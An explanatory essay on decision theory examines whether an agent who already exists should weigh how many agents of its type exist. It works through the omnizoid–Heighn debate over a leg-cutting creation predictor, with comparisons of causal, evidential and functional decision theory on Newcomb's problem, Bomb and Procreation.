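# Should an agent that already exists care how many agents of its type exist?

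## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose a predictor can foresee almost perfectly what people will do, and it creates only people it expects to cut off their own legs later. You would rather keep your legs than lose them, but you would rather live without them than never exist. Given that you already exist, should you cut them off?

The puzzle belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. It comes from a 2023 exchange of posts between two bloggers, omnizoid and Heighn. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid (2023) offered a rough version as an objection to functional decision theory, a recent account of rational choice whose followers would cut. Heighn's reply, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, stated the conditions more exactly, much as they stand above, and accepted the conclusion because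 an agent who would refuse would never have existed. In a further post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid adopted Heighn's wording as a precise summary but still disagreed.

omnizoid's reason for keeping the legs is general. Once you exist, the argument runs, "you don't care about other agents in the reference class". Call this the irrelevance claim: an agent who already exists should give no weight, in deciding, to how many agents of its type exist or would have existed. The claim matters most in creation cases, where whether an agent comes to exist depends on how it, or something deciding as it does, would choose. Assessing it takes some decision theory and also some theory of self-locating belief, which concerns what an agent should believe about who and where it is, and about how many others share its position.

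### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The main theories in this dispute share a formula. An agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much it wants that outcome (its utility), multiplies each number by the probability of the outcome if it acts in a certain way, and adds up the products. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act *a*, for an agent who has observed *x*, as

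EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) × U(oⱼ)

where the *o*ⱼ are the outcomes, U gives their utilities, and the hooked arrow stands for "if". The theories disagree about that "if". Imagine an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learned that she had taken the $1 might infer that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But ask what *would* happen if she took the $1, with the rest of the scene as it is, and the answer is that she would be $99 poorer. Reading the "if" as news about the world gives evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best, given what you know. Reading it as a question about effects gives causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation.

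Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a case in which these differ. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has since gone away, and the agent may take both boxes or only box B.

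A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let *p* be her probability that box B is full. Nothing she does now can affect its contents, so *p* is the same whichever act she considers. Taking box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

An EDT agent takes only box B. If she learned that she had done so, she would be 99% confident that the box was full, so she values taking it alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, she would be only 1% confident that box B was full, so she values taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

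Functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, gives the same two figures by another route. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of her decision function wherever anything computes that function. Her own brain computes it, and so, near enough, does the predictor's model of her. When she imagines the output changing, she imagines her act and the prediction changing together. She does not suppose that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation subjunctive dependence: one decision function fixes both events, whether or not either causes the other. (omnizoid's 2023 post has "subjective dependence" for the same thing, which looks like a slip, and Heighn's reply restores "subjunctive".)

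EDT and FDT agree here partly by coincidence. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (from the blog Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) describes a predictor who only checks whether the agent once had a professor who took both boxes. This predictor doesn't model anyone's decision, so an FDT agent takes both boxes, but an EDT agent still leaves the $1,000 as long as her choice remains evidence about the professor.

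### When the agent can see the money

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, while *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) credits it to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees $1,000,000 in box B and $1,000 in the other box.

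A CDT agent reasons as before and takes both boxes. An EDT agent took only box B in the opaque version because doing so was evidence that it held the million. Now she can see what box B holds, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She compares a certain $1,001,000 with a certain $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An FDT agent still takes only box B. She reasons that the predictor modelled the same procedure she runs on seeing two full boxes, so if that procedure leads to taking both, the predictor will most likely have left box B empty.

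The FDT agent's unusual view of what depends on her choice does not explain her restraint. MacDermott and colleagues separate two features that FDT combines. One is the kind of dependence an agent counts, which can be evidential, causal, or functional. The other is whether the agent updates, meaning whether, before comparing her options, she revises her probabilities in light of what she has observed. Each of the three kinds of dependence can be paired with updating or not updating, which gives six theories.

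| Theory | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | box B only | both boxes | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | box B only | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT without updating | box B only | box B only | defect |
| EDT without updating | box B only | box B only | cooperate |
| FDT | box B only | box B only | cooperate |

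In the last column, an agent and her exact psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, mutual cooperation pays each of them $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither twin can observe anything before choosing, so updating makes no difference, and the theories' answers differ only because they treat dependence differently. Under the two causal theories, the agent defects because her choice has no effect on the other room.

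In the transparent column, the choice depends only on whether the agent updates. Agents who update take both boxes, even if they accept everything FDT implies about dependence, and agents who don't update leave the $1,000. Even a CDT agent leaves it if she stops updating and chooses a rule for her behaviour instead of a single act, because the rule was in place before the prediction and helped to cause it.

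An agent learns that it exists, just as it learns that the million is in the box, and in both cases a predictor brought about the welcome fact because of a forecast. An EDT agent who takes her existence as known keeps her legs for the same reason that she takes both transparent boxes. So thinking CDT mistaken about the opaque boxes, or about the twins, does not by itself give someone a reason to cut. The Bentham's Bulldog essay makes the parallel easier to see by replacing creation with a case in which everyone is asleep and the predictor wakes only the people it expects to cut off a leg thirty years later. The sleeper's problem has the same structure, with "I am awake" in place of "I exist".

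### Acts and policies, before and after

An act is a single thing done in a single situation. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. With transparent boxes there are two things the agent might see, box B full or box B empty, and two acts available on each sight, so there are four policies if we leave out randomising. Using the predictor's 99% accuracy, their values before the agent looks are:

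| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take box B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take box B only | take box B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take box B only | $10,010 |

The top figure combines a 99% chance of the million with a 1% chance that the predictor errs and leaves box B empty, in which case the agent collects the $1,000 from box A. The debate is about the first column. The predictor forecasts only what the agent does on seeing box B full, so nobody in the debate recommends passing up the $1,000 when it is empty.

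In some versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts only whether the agent will take one box or two. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent following the last policy in the table would then falsify every forecast. She takes both boxes if she sees a million and only one if she sees an empty box. The predictor avoids this problem if it forecasts her policy, or her response to one particular observation. The same is true in creation cases. Most of the people the leg-cutting predictor considers are never created, so it has to forecast what each of them would do if created.

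Values like those in the table are *ex ante*: they use the probabilities an agent holds before it learns its situation, which in creation cases includes the fact that it exists. *Ex post* values use the probabilities the agent holds when it chooses, after learning its situation. (Some authors call these values *ex interim* and reserve *ex post* for values calculated once all uncertainty is resolved.) The policy of leaving the $1,000 has an *ex ante* value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for the policy of taking both boxes. For an agent looking at two full boxes, leaving the $1,000 has an *ex post* value of $1,000,000, compared with $1,001,000 for taking both. Updateless choice means carrying out the policy that is best *ex ante* even after learning facts that make another act better *ex post*. MacDermott and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 post by Wei Dai.

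CDT, EDT and updateless agents all agree that someone who has advance notice and can bind herself should sign a contract, before the predictor makes her forecast, to leave the $1,000 if she sees a full box. CDT and EDT agents disagree with the updateless agent about what someone who never signed should do once she sees the money. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it would have been rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to predictably act as though one had.

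Defenders of FDT also argue that their agents end up richer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report published on his blog, replies that this depends on how one measures. A participant already standing before the transparent boxes does better by taking both, whether box B is full or empty. In that sense CDT agents do better in each situation they could be in. FDT agents do better when the comparison also counts which situations each sort of agent gets into, since they find the million far more often. Schwarz grants that the wider comparison makes sense, for instance to an engineer designing an agent, but still thinks that someone who can see the money should take both boxes. Both comparisons are legitimate, so the winnings cannot settle whether to judge *ex ante* or *ex post*. A creation case makes the *ex ante* side harder to defend in one respect,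 because the agent did not exist earlier to hold the relevant probabilities.

### Three meanings of "reference class"

omnizoid's remark about "other agents in the reference class" leaves open which agents those are. The phrase can pick out at least three groups, and the irrelevance claim is more plausible of some than of others.

omnizoid evidently has in mind the agents who share a disposition, of whom some share get created. In the leg-cutting case these are all the possible people who would cut, and the next sentence of omnizoid's argument is about agents who make their decisions after they already exist. Members of this group need have nothing in common beyond what they would do. One might cut after working through a treatise on decision theory and another because of a vow, and the predictor would create both.

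Heighn's reply concerns instances of one decision procedure. An instance is a single run of the procedure, such as a person thinking the matter over or a predictor's model of that person. Heighn argues that your procedure makes the decision more than once, because it also makes it in the predictor's head while the predictor is considering whether to create you. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) likewise presents FDT as a theory about multiple implementations of the same mathematical function. The person with the vow shares a disposition with the treatise-reader but is not an instance of the treatise-reader's procedure. The predictor's model is an instance of that procedure, even if it never exists outside the predictor's head.

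In the theory of self-locating belief, a reference class is a set of observers from which an agent treats itself as randomly drawn. The two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence are the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which requires a reference class, and the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours possible worlds with more observers who have the agent's evidence. The reference class affects what an agent should believe, and it affects what the agent should do only through those beliefs. If a predictor's model of the agent has no experiences, it is plausibly not an observer, and so not in the reference class, but it is still an instance.

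An agent can therefore ignore one of these groups and attend to another. An FDT agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma may not care about her twin's winnings, but she still takes the twin's choice into account, because the same function determines both choices and her own payoff depends on both. Suppose instead that a CDT agent is wholly selfish and counts only causal dependence. She knows that a coin toss decided whether one person or a thousand people would wake in rooms like hers, and someone offers her a bet on how it landed. She needs a probability for heads, and SIA and SSA can give her different ones, depending on how many observers each outcome would have produced.

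## The argument that existing agents can ignore the rest of their type

omnizoid never set the argument out in steps, but the posts exchanged with Heighn supply nearly all of them. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid argues that people who already exist "have no reason to lose out on free value", and that every agent in the leg-cutting story decides after coming into existence. In the later post, omnizoid adds that once you exist, no act of yours carries any chance of your not existing. Put in order, the argument is:

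1. The agent is certain that it exists.
2. Nothing the agent does can change that, or change who else the predictor created.
3. Only what an act can change gives the agent a reason for or against the act.
4. So if the predictor's earlier choice depends on the agent's act in some way that is not causal, the dependence gives the agent no reason.

An agent who cuts then loses her legs and gains nothing. The claim that she can ignore the rest of her type entirely also needs a premise that omnizoid leaves unstated, that she cares only about the instance now deliberating. This premise makes little difference if only the effects of her choice count, because even an agent who wanted more people like her to exist couldn't add to their number by cutting. It matters more for an agent who also accepts non-causal kinds of dependence.

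### Where Heighn disagrees

A commenter on omnizoid's later post doubts that the agent can be certain she exists, since she might be the predictor's model of a person. Schwarz, answering a similar suggestion, wrote that he was sure he was the real version of himself. Heighn instead disputes the premise about what the agent can change, arguing in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5* that if the predictor ran your decision procedure, that procedure had already made your decision in the predictor's head before you existed.

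The problem with this argument is that "change" can mean two things. If changing something means causing it to be different, both sides accept that the agent can't change whom the predictor created, but they disagree about whether only effects give reasons. The claim that only effects do is more or less CDT, so an FDT agent never accepted it. If an agent also changes whatever she settles by settling the output of her decision function, an FDT agent can agree that only what she can change gives her reasons, but she will say that she can change whom the predictor created. The argument works only if "change" has the same meaning throughout, and Heighn can reject a premise on either meaning.

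Even without FDT, there is more than one way to define what an act brings about. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), published in *Mind*, defends judging an act by what would likely happen if one performed it, and distinguishes this from judging it by what it causes. The two can differ when an act causes a good outcome that another cause would have produced anyway. The distinction doesn't help Heighn, because both tests favour keeping the legs. Keeping them doesn't cause the agent never to have existed, and on the ordinary understanding of "if", she would still exist if she kept them, so only FDT's own reading of "if" favours cutting.

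Heighn's reply also depends on how the predictor works. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor doesn't have to run anything like your decision procedure. Suppose the leg-cutting predictor created people only from families in which most members would cut. It could still be right most of the time, but an FDT agent would keep her legs, just as she takes both boxes when the predictor only asks about her professor. Heighn complained in a comment to omnizoid that the first description of the case had left out subjunctive dependence.

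### A shorter route to the same verdict

An EDT agent rejects the premise that only effects give reasons, but she still keeps her legs. Let E be the fact that she exists. Among candidates in general, being a cutter goes with being created, so someone who didn't yet know E would take "I will cut" as good news about it. Once she knows E, neither act can tell her anything more:

P(E | cut, E) = P(E | keep, E) = 1

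She has only to compare a life with legs and a life without. The same goes for an agent who follows FDT with updating.

The irrelevance claim does not need the causal premises that Heighn attacks. An agent has no reason to cut if she is certain that she exists, uses that certainty when weighing her options, and cares only about this instance of herself. Heighn's remark about the decision in the predictor's head links cutting to being created, but to act on that link, the agent must also weigh her options as though she had not yet learned that the predictor created her.

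The argument depends on its unstated premise about values, because an EDT agent who wanted many people like her to exist could take her own cutting as evidence that similar candidates would cut too, and therefore that the predictor had created more of them.

### The case in numbers

Give a life with legs a value of 100, a life without them 40, and never existing 0. Suppose the predictor forecasts candidates of either type correctly 99% of the time. *Ex ante*, the two policies are worth:

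cut: 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 0 = 39.6

keep: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

For someone who knows that she exists, cutting is worth 40 and keeping is worth 100. The predictor's accuracy and the value of never existing no longer affect the calculation.

Cutting can be the better policy *ex ante* even if the predictor is fairly mediocre. With accuracy *p*, cutting is worth 40*p* and keeping is worth 100(1 − *p*), so cutting is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on how bad it is to lose one's legs. If a life without them were worth only 10, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 91%. If such a life were worse than never existing, no accuracy would be enough, which is why Heighn's statement of the case ranks the three outcomes.

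The predictor has to make some mistakes. If it never did, nobody could both exist and keep her legs, which is the outcome with a value of 100. A commenter made this point about Schwarz's examples in January 2019, arguing that perfect prediction makes most of the situations where CDT agents do better logically impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant all of the cases to allow for error. Heighn's version also allows for error, because its predictor is only "almost" perfect.

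If there are 1,000 candidates of each type, the predictor creates 990 of the cutters and the 10 keepers it mistakes for cutters.

| | Cutters | Keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Created | 990 | 10 |
| Total value | 39,600 | 1,000 |
| Value per candidate | 39.6 | 1 |
| Value per existing agent | 40 | 100 |

Whether cutters or keepers do better depends on whether we average over all candidates, which favours cutters, or only over agents who exist, which favours keepers. Heighn uses the first average in defending cutting on the grounds that agents who would refuse don't get to exist. omnizoid uses the second when listing cases in which CDT agents come out ahead, noting that a CDT agent who is lucky enough to exist has "an extra leg".

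Abram Demski and Schwarz defend different denominators. Demski, a supporter of FDT, argues in the comments on MacAskill's critique that a decision problem should always come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. He would judge agents by how well they deal with the construction as a whole. In the leg-cutting case, the construction is the predictor's process of creating some candidates and passing over others, so his standard favours counting per candidate. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test than selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove that it is the right test.

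Counting per existing agent leaves out the 990 keepers whom the predictor passed over, which is like judging how dangerous a climb is by asking only the people who came back. Counting per candidate instead enters those 990 as zeros, as if things had gone badly for them, when no such people exist. From the table, an existing agent who hasn't made up her mind can work out that 99% of the people in her position will cut. She could use that to bet on her own behaviour, but it doesn't show that she would gain by cutting.

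### Whether it can pay to be irrational

omnizoid agrees that it is better to be the type of agent who cuts, and still holds that cutting is irrational. Sometimes, on this view, it pays to be irrational. If a demon pays only irrational people, the irrational get richer, and that doesn't make them rational.

The idea predates this exchange. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory, and a commenter on omnizoid's later post traces it to Thomas Schelling and to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. One of Schwarz's examples is blackmail. A blackmailer has a reason to threaten someone who will pay to keep a secret, but she would leave him alone if she knew that he would rather ruin them both than pay. He is therefore better off being the sort of person who would refuse. Once she has threatened him, though, paying is better for him than ruin, and Schwarz says that the victim can no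 longer choose not to be blackmailed.

omnizoid, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), the post that started the exchange, made the numbers extreme. A blackmailer demands one dollar, and there is only a one in a googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) that he picks someone who would refuse. omnizoid thinks it would be crazy not to pay. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, puts the damage from refusing at $1,000,000 and compares a near-certain loss of one dollar with a one in a googol chance of losing the million. Refusing wins easily. Heighn suggests asking which decision theory you would want to run, knowing that you might meet this blackmailer.

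omnizoid thinks that is the wrong question, and Heighn thinks it is the only one. According to Heighn, to ask what type of agent to be is already to ask what to do in the case at hand. The only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it, and having such a procedure makes you the type of agent who does it. So if it is wise to cut, you should want to be a cutter, and if you should want to be a cutter, it is wise to cut.

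omnizoid objects that Heighn asserts the equivalence without argument. That seems a little unfair, since there is an argument, but it establishes less than Heighn needs. It shows that the people who cut are exactly the people whose procedures lead them to cut. It doesn't say when to ask the two questions. Asked *ex ante*, both favour cutting, by 39.6 to 1. Asked by someone who already exists, both favour keeping, by 100 to 40, because from then on the best type of agent for her to be is one who keeps her legs. Heighn can be right that the questions always get the same answer at any one time, and omnizoid can still be right that an existing agent should keep her legs. They disagree about whether she should use what she has learned, and contrasting acts with types tends to hide this.

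omnizoid also offers what is meant to be a knock-down argument that rationality doesn't always pay. Along with the lucky keeper, the examples include a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, gangs who beat up followers of FDT, and a demon who tortures only very rational people. A commenter replies that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds to the agent's choice of boxes, whatever theory led to the choice. The examples do show that a world can be set up to punish rational people. That is enough to refute anyone who thinks that whatever pays is rational. It doesn't show that the leg-cutting predictor punishes rational people, because cutting might be the rational choice.

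MacAskill separates acts from dispositions more carefully. He suggests assessing anything, whether an act, a character or a rule, by its own expected utility. An act can then be irrational even though it results from a disposition that was rational to have. MacAskill dislikes the label "rational irrationality", which people sometimes use for such behaviour, because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational.

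His account fits blackmail well, since a man can have a spiteful character before anyone thinks of threatening him, and that character protects him. It fits the leg-cutting case less well, because the created person did not exist before the predictor made its forecast and so could not yet have had the disposition to cut. Once she has the disposition, it can only lead her to lose her legs. Someone who judges dispositions by their effects could call the predictor's blueprint for a cutter good, but could not say that the disposition has benefited its owner since she acquired it. The Bentham's Bulldog essay, omnizoid's 2026 restatement of the case, avoids this problem by using a sleeper. The sleeper already has the disposition when the predictor decides whether to wake her, so the disposition can help cause her to be woken.

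Some readers suspect that the argument is mostly about a word. One commenter on the exchange proposes replacing "rational" with "useful". On that reading, CDT is about which act is most useful in a given situation, while theories like FDT are about which decision procedure is most useful in general and what an agent following it would do. In the 2026 essay, omnizoid insists that decision theories concern only which decisions are wise, and a commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy calls this defining one's way to victory. The complaint is reasonable as far as the term "decision theory" goes. But someone who has just discovered that she exists, and who has a saw in front of her, still needs to know what to do, and she can ask that without using the word "rational".

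Habits and reputation can also confuse matters. A reader of omnizoid's post defends FDT by arguing that if you skip exercise today you will probably skip it tomorrow, so you should ask what kind of person you want to be. A later comment in the thread notes that skipping today helps cause skipping tomorrow, so a CDT agent can take that into account too. The disputed cases exclude such effects. Schwarz stipulates that the victim will never face a similar threat again. To keep the leg-cutting case in dispute, we should likewise suppose that nobody will later reward a cutter for having kept to her policy.

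### Bomb, and money in plain sight

In his critique, MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world, and of how much utility each act would bring her, should choose the act with the most utility. By this principle, an existing agent in the leg-cutting case should keep her legs, because she knows that keeping them will give her 100 and cutting them off will give her 40.

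MacAskill uses the principle against FDT in a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100, but MacAskill says an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death.

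The description leaves open what the simulated version of you saw. One commenter on MacAskill's post notes that if it saw an empty Left box, taking Left was the obvious choice for it, and a person who now sees a bomb should take Right under any of the theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left, and the theories do disagree about this version.

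FDT's defenders accept the conclusion. Heighn's earlier post, *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), values a life at $1,000,000. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of $1,000,000 divided by a trillion trillion, while the policy of taking Right costs about $100. Taking Left is worse only for someone who values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Heighn answers the objection that the bomb is right there with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver gives a stranded traveller a lift only if he foresees that she will pay him once they reach town. When she arrives, she could object that she is already in town, and Heighn thinks the presence of the bomb is just as irrelevant. Heighn also argues that one should apply Guaranteed Payoffs the first time the decision is made, in the predictor's head, where choosing Left almost guarantees surviving without having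 to pay.

This last reply is weak. Guaranteed Payoffs applies to an agent who knows what state of the world she is in. If the predictor's model sees a bomb before deciding, it has the same evidence as you, and on that evidence Left looks fatal. One can conclude that Left is free only by using the probabilities that held before anyone saw a bomb, and an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs does not do that.

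Demski defends judging choices by the earlier probabilities. He compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. MacAskill had worried that this means ignoring what one learns. For example, someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches might have to keep choosing avocado even after tasting both kinds and finding that they prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like, so someone following it picks hummus.

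His answer also shows where updateless choice differs from ordinary learning. Whether you discover a taste for hummus doesn't depend on what you would do after discovering it, but in Bomb, whether you see a bomb depends heavily on what you would do if you saw one. The same is true of seeing the million in the transparent boxes and of existing in the leg-cutting case. MacAskill's principle applies equally to all of these cases and doesn't mention existence.

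The cases do differ in how often the updateless agent has to pay.

| Case | What the agent already knows | What the updateless act costs her | How many agents with that policy face the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | There is a bomb in Left | Her life | 1 in a trillion trillion |
| Transparent boxes | Box B is full | $1,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Leg-cutting | She exists | Her legs | 99 in 100 |

Heighn and Demski can say that people who would take Left in Bomb almost never burn. They can't say anything similar about cutters, nearly all of whom lose their legs. But a cutter has benefited from her policy, since the predictor created her because of it, while the person who burns in Bomb got no benefit from hers, because the predictor was wrong about her. Someone might therefore think it reasonable to accept a loss in return for a benefit already received and still refuse to take Left in Bomb. This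 position conflicts with both sides' principles, since under Guaranteed Payoffs the agent should refuse in both cases, and an updateless agent accepts the loss in both.

MacAskill expects the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that a reasoner should be certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that one could restate the principle for near-certainty. His reply is easier to defend when the fact is the agent's own existence than when it is what a note says. A note could be a lie, and a commenter on Heighn's post thinks that is far more likely than an error by such a predictor. An agent who is deliberating has no comparable doubt about whether she exists, unless she might be the predictor's model.

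omnizoid sees one difference between existence and other benefits. When a commenter suggested making the same argument with Parfit's hitchhiker, omnizoid agreed that one could, but noted that the hitchhiker acts before she reaches town, so there is an earlier time at which she can try to be rational. A created person has no such time. This may make keeping one's legs feel more obviously right than refusing to pay the driver, but omnizoid's own reasoning doesn't depend on it. The sleeper in the 2026 essay existed before the predictor decided whether to wake her, and omnizoid thinks she should keep her leg too.

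Another difference from Newcomb's problem explains why CDT and EDT agents agree about the leg-cutting case. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who can't see inside the box can treat her choice as evidence about whether it contains the million dollars. In the leg-cutting case, she already knows that she exists, so her choice gives her no further evidence about that. But someone who would leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million can't defend keeping her legs just by pointing out that she already exists, because she leaves the $1,000 when she already knows the million is there.

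## When existence depends on one's own choice

An FDT agent does not take the $1,000 she can see, but she cuts off her legs only if the predictor computed her decision. So in any creation case she has to know what besides her own brain computes her decision function, and for that she needs a more exact account of subjunctive dependence.

### Calculators, scribes and lesions

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336, though no signal passes between them. The match would be just as reliable if humans had built one calculator and aliens across the universe had built the other, so it does not require a shared history. Soares and Levinstein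 say such systems have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

A scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, so what she writes depends causally on the calculator. What she writes also depends subjunctively on the sum, because she would have written something else if the sum had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink, the match in colour is only a correlation, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green calculator.

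The scribe doesn't fit the definition as worded, since she copies the sum without computing it. But her note and the second calculator both meet a looser condition, in that they would be different if the function's output were different. An FDT agent applies this test when it compares two acts. It imagines changes in everything that depends in this way on the output of its decision function, and in nothing else. Errors in a predictor's model of the agent weaken this dependence without removing it.

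Yudkowsky and Soares also give the rule as a formula. Let V be the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and *x* her observations. The two theories then choose the act *a* with the highest value of

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, and "do" means setting one item in the graph and recalculating only what lies downstream of it. A CDT agent considers only worlds in which she observes *x*, and in those she sets her physical act. An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function for the input *x* and keeps the worlds in which she never observes *x*, so she can still count worlds in which nobody created her. Both agents need the graph first. Researchers have methods for working out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for subjunctive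 dependence that isn't causal, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

The smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, shows how a correlation can mislead. In its imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't cause the cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because neither the lesion nor the tumour computes her decision. The probabilities are the same in Newcomb's problem, but there the FDT agent gives up $1,000 because a predictor models her.

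Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion problem is badly confused, because the agent must somehow not know her own desires, and because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation would disappear. They still use it as the standard example of a correlation that a sensible agent ignores.

### A father who followed FDT

Schwarz objects to FDT with a creation case called Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather live miserably than not exist.

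If you follow FDT too, your father apparently computed your decision function when he made his own choice. If its output had been "no children", you would probably not exist. So you have children and live miserably, while a CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives well.

The leg-cutting predictor at least responds to your dispositions, whereas your father knew nothing about them. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent still takes her father's choice into account, just because the same theory produced it.

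Heighn put figures on the case in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. A life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with them is worth $100,000, and an FDT agent who has children had a 99% chance of existing. For that agent, the options are worth:

have children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000

have none: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

If the father's choice matches the agent's with probability *p*, having children is better when $100,000*p* is more than $1,000,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10/11 (about 91%). An FDT agent who was only 80% sure that her father's choice would match hers would value having children at $80,000 and not having them at $200,000, so she would not have them.

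Heighn says that a CDT agent, whose father did have children, makes $990,000 more than an FDT agent. That figure is the CDT agent's $1,000,000 minus $10,000, but $10,000 is the value of the option the FDT agent turns down. She expects $99,000 from the option she takes, which makes the difference $901,000. That figure still compares a CDT agent who certainly exists with an FDT agent who might not. If both exist, the difference is $900,000.

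It is also unclear whether the father could have faced the same choice. A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out in 2019 that the father needed a reason to make himself miserable. He had one only if he thought his own father had reasoned the same way, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor without such a father would have had no children, so none of his descendants would exist. Another reader argued in 2022 that the father's decision must therefore have been different from the child's. Schwarz replied that he had claimed only that the agent has *reason to believe* her father faced the same choice.

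His answer does make the case possible. An agent's beliefs are part of the input to her decision function. A founder who knows that no FDT father came before him has a different input from his descendants, and he has no children. The family can begin only if the founder has the same evidence as his descendants and wrongly concludes that he had such a father, because then his input is the same as theirs and he has children. In an actual family, parents and children know different things about their ancestors, and each difference makes it less likely that they are running the same function on the same input.

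### Which father makes the comparison fair?

Heighn objects that FDT and CDT agents face different problems in Procreation, because the father followed FDT in both cases. In Heighn's replacement, Procreation*, the father followed the same decision procedure as the agent. An FDT agent's father had children, and so does she. A CDT agent's father almost certainly had none, so the CDT agent almost certainly doesn't exist. Heighn concludes that FDT beats CDT in Procreation*.

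Yudkowsky and Soares would have some grounds for preferring Procreation* to Procreation. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, but one in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT is not. In a footnote, they imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, a CDT agent, might win. They would rather compare Fiona's result with the one Carl gets when the copy is of him. The father in Procreation has the same role as the copy, and an FDT child can't choose differently from him as a CDT child can. If each child's father instead follows the same decision theory as the child, Procreation becomes Procreation*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit, however, that they have no general method for converting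 unfair problems in this way.

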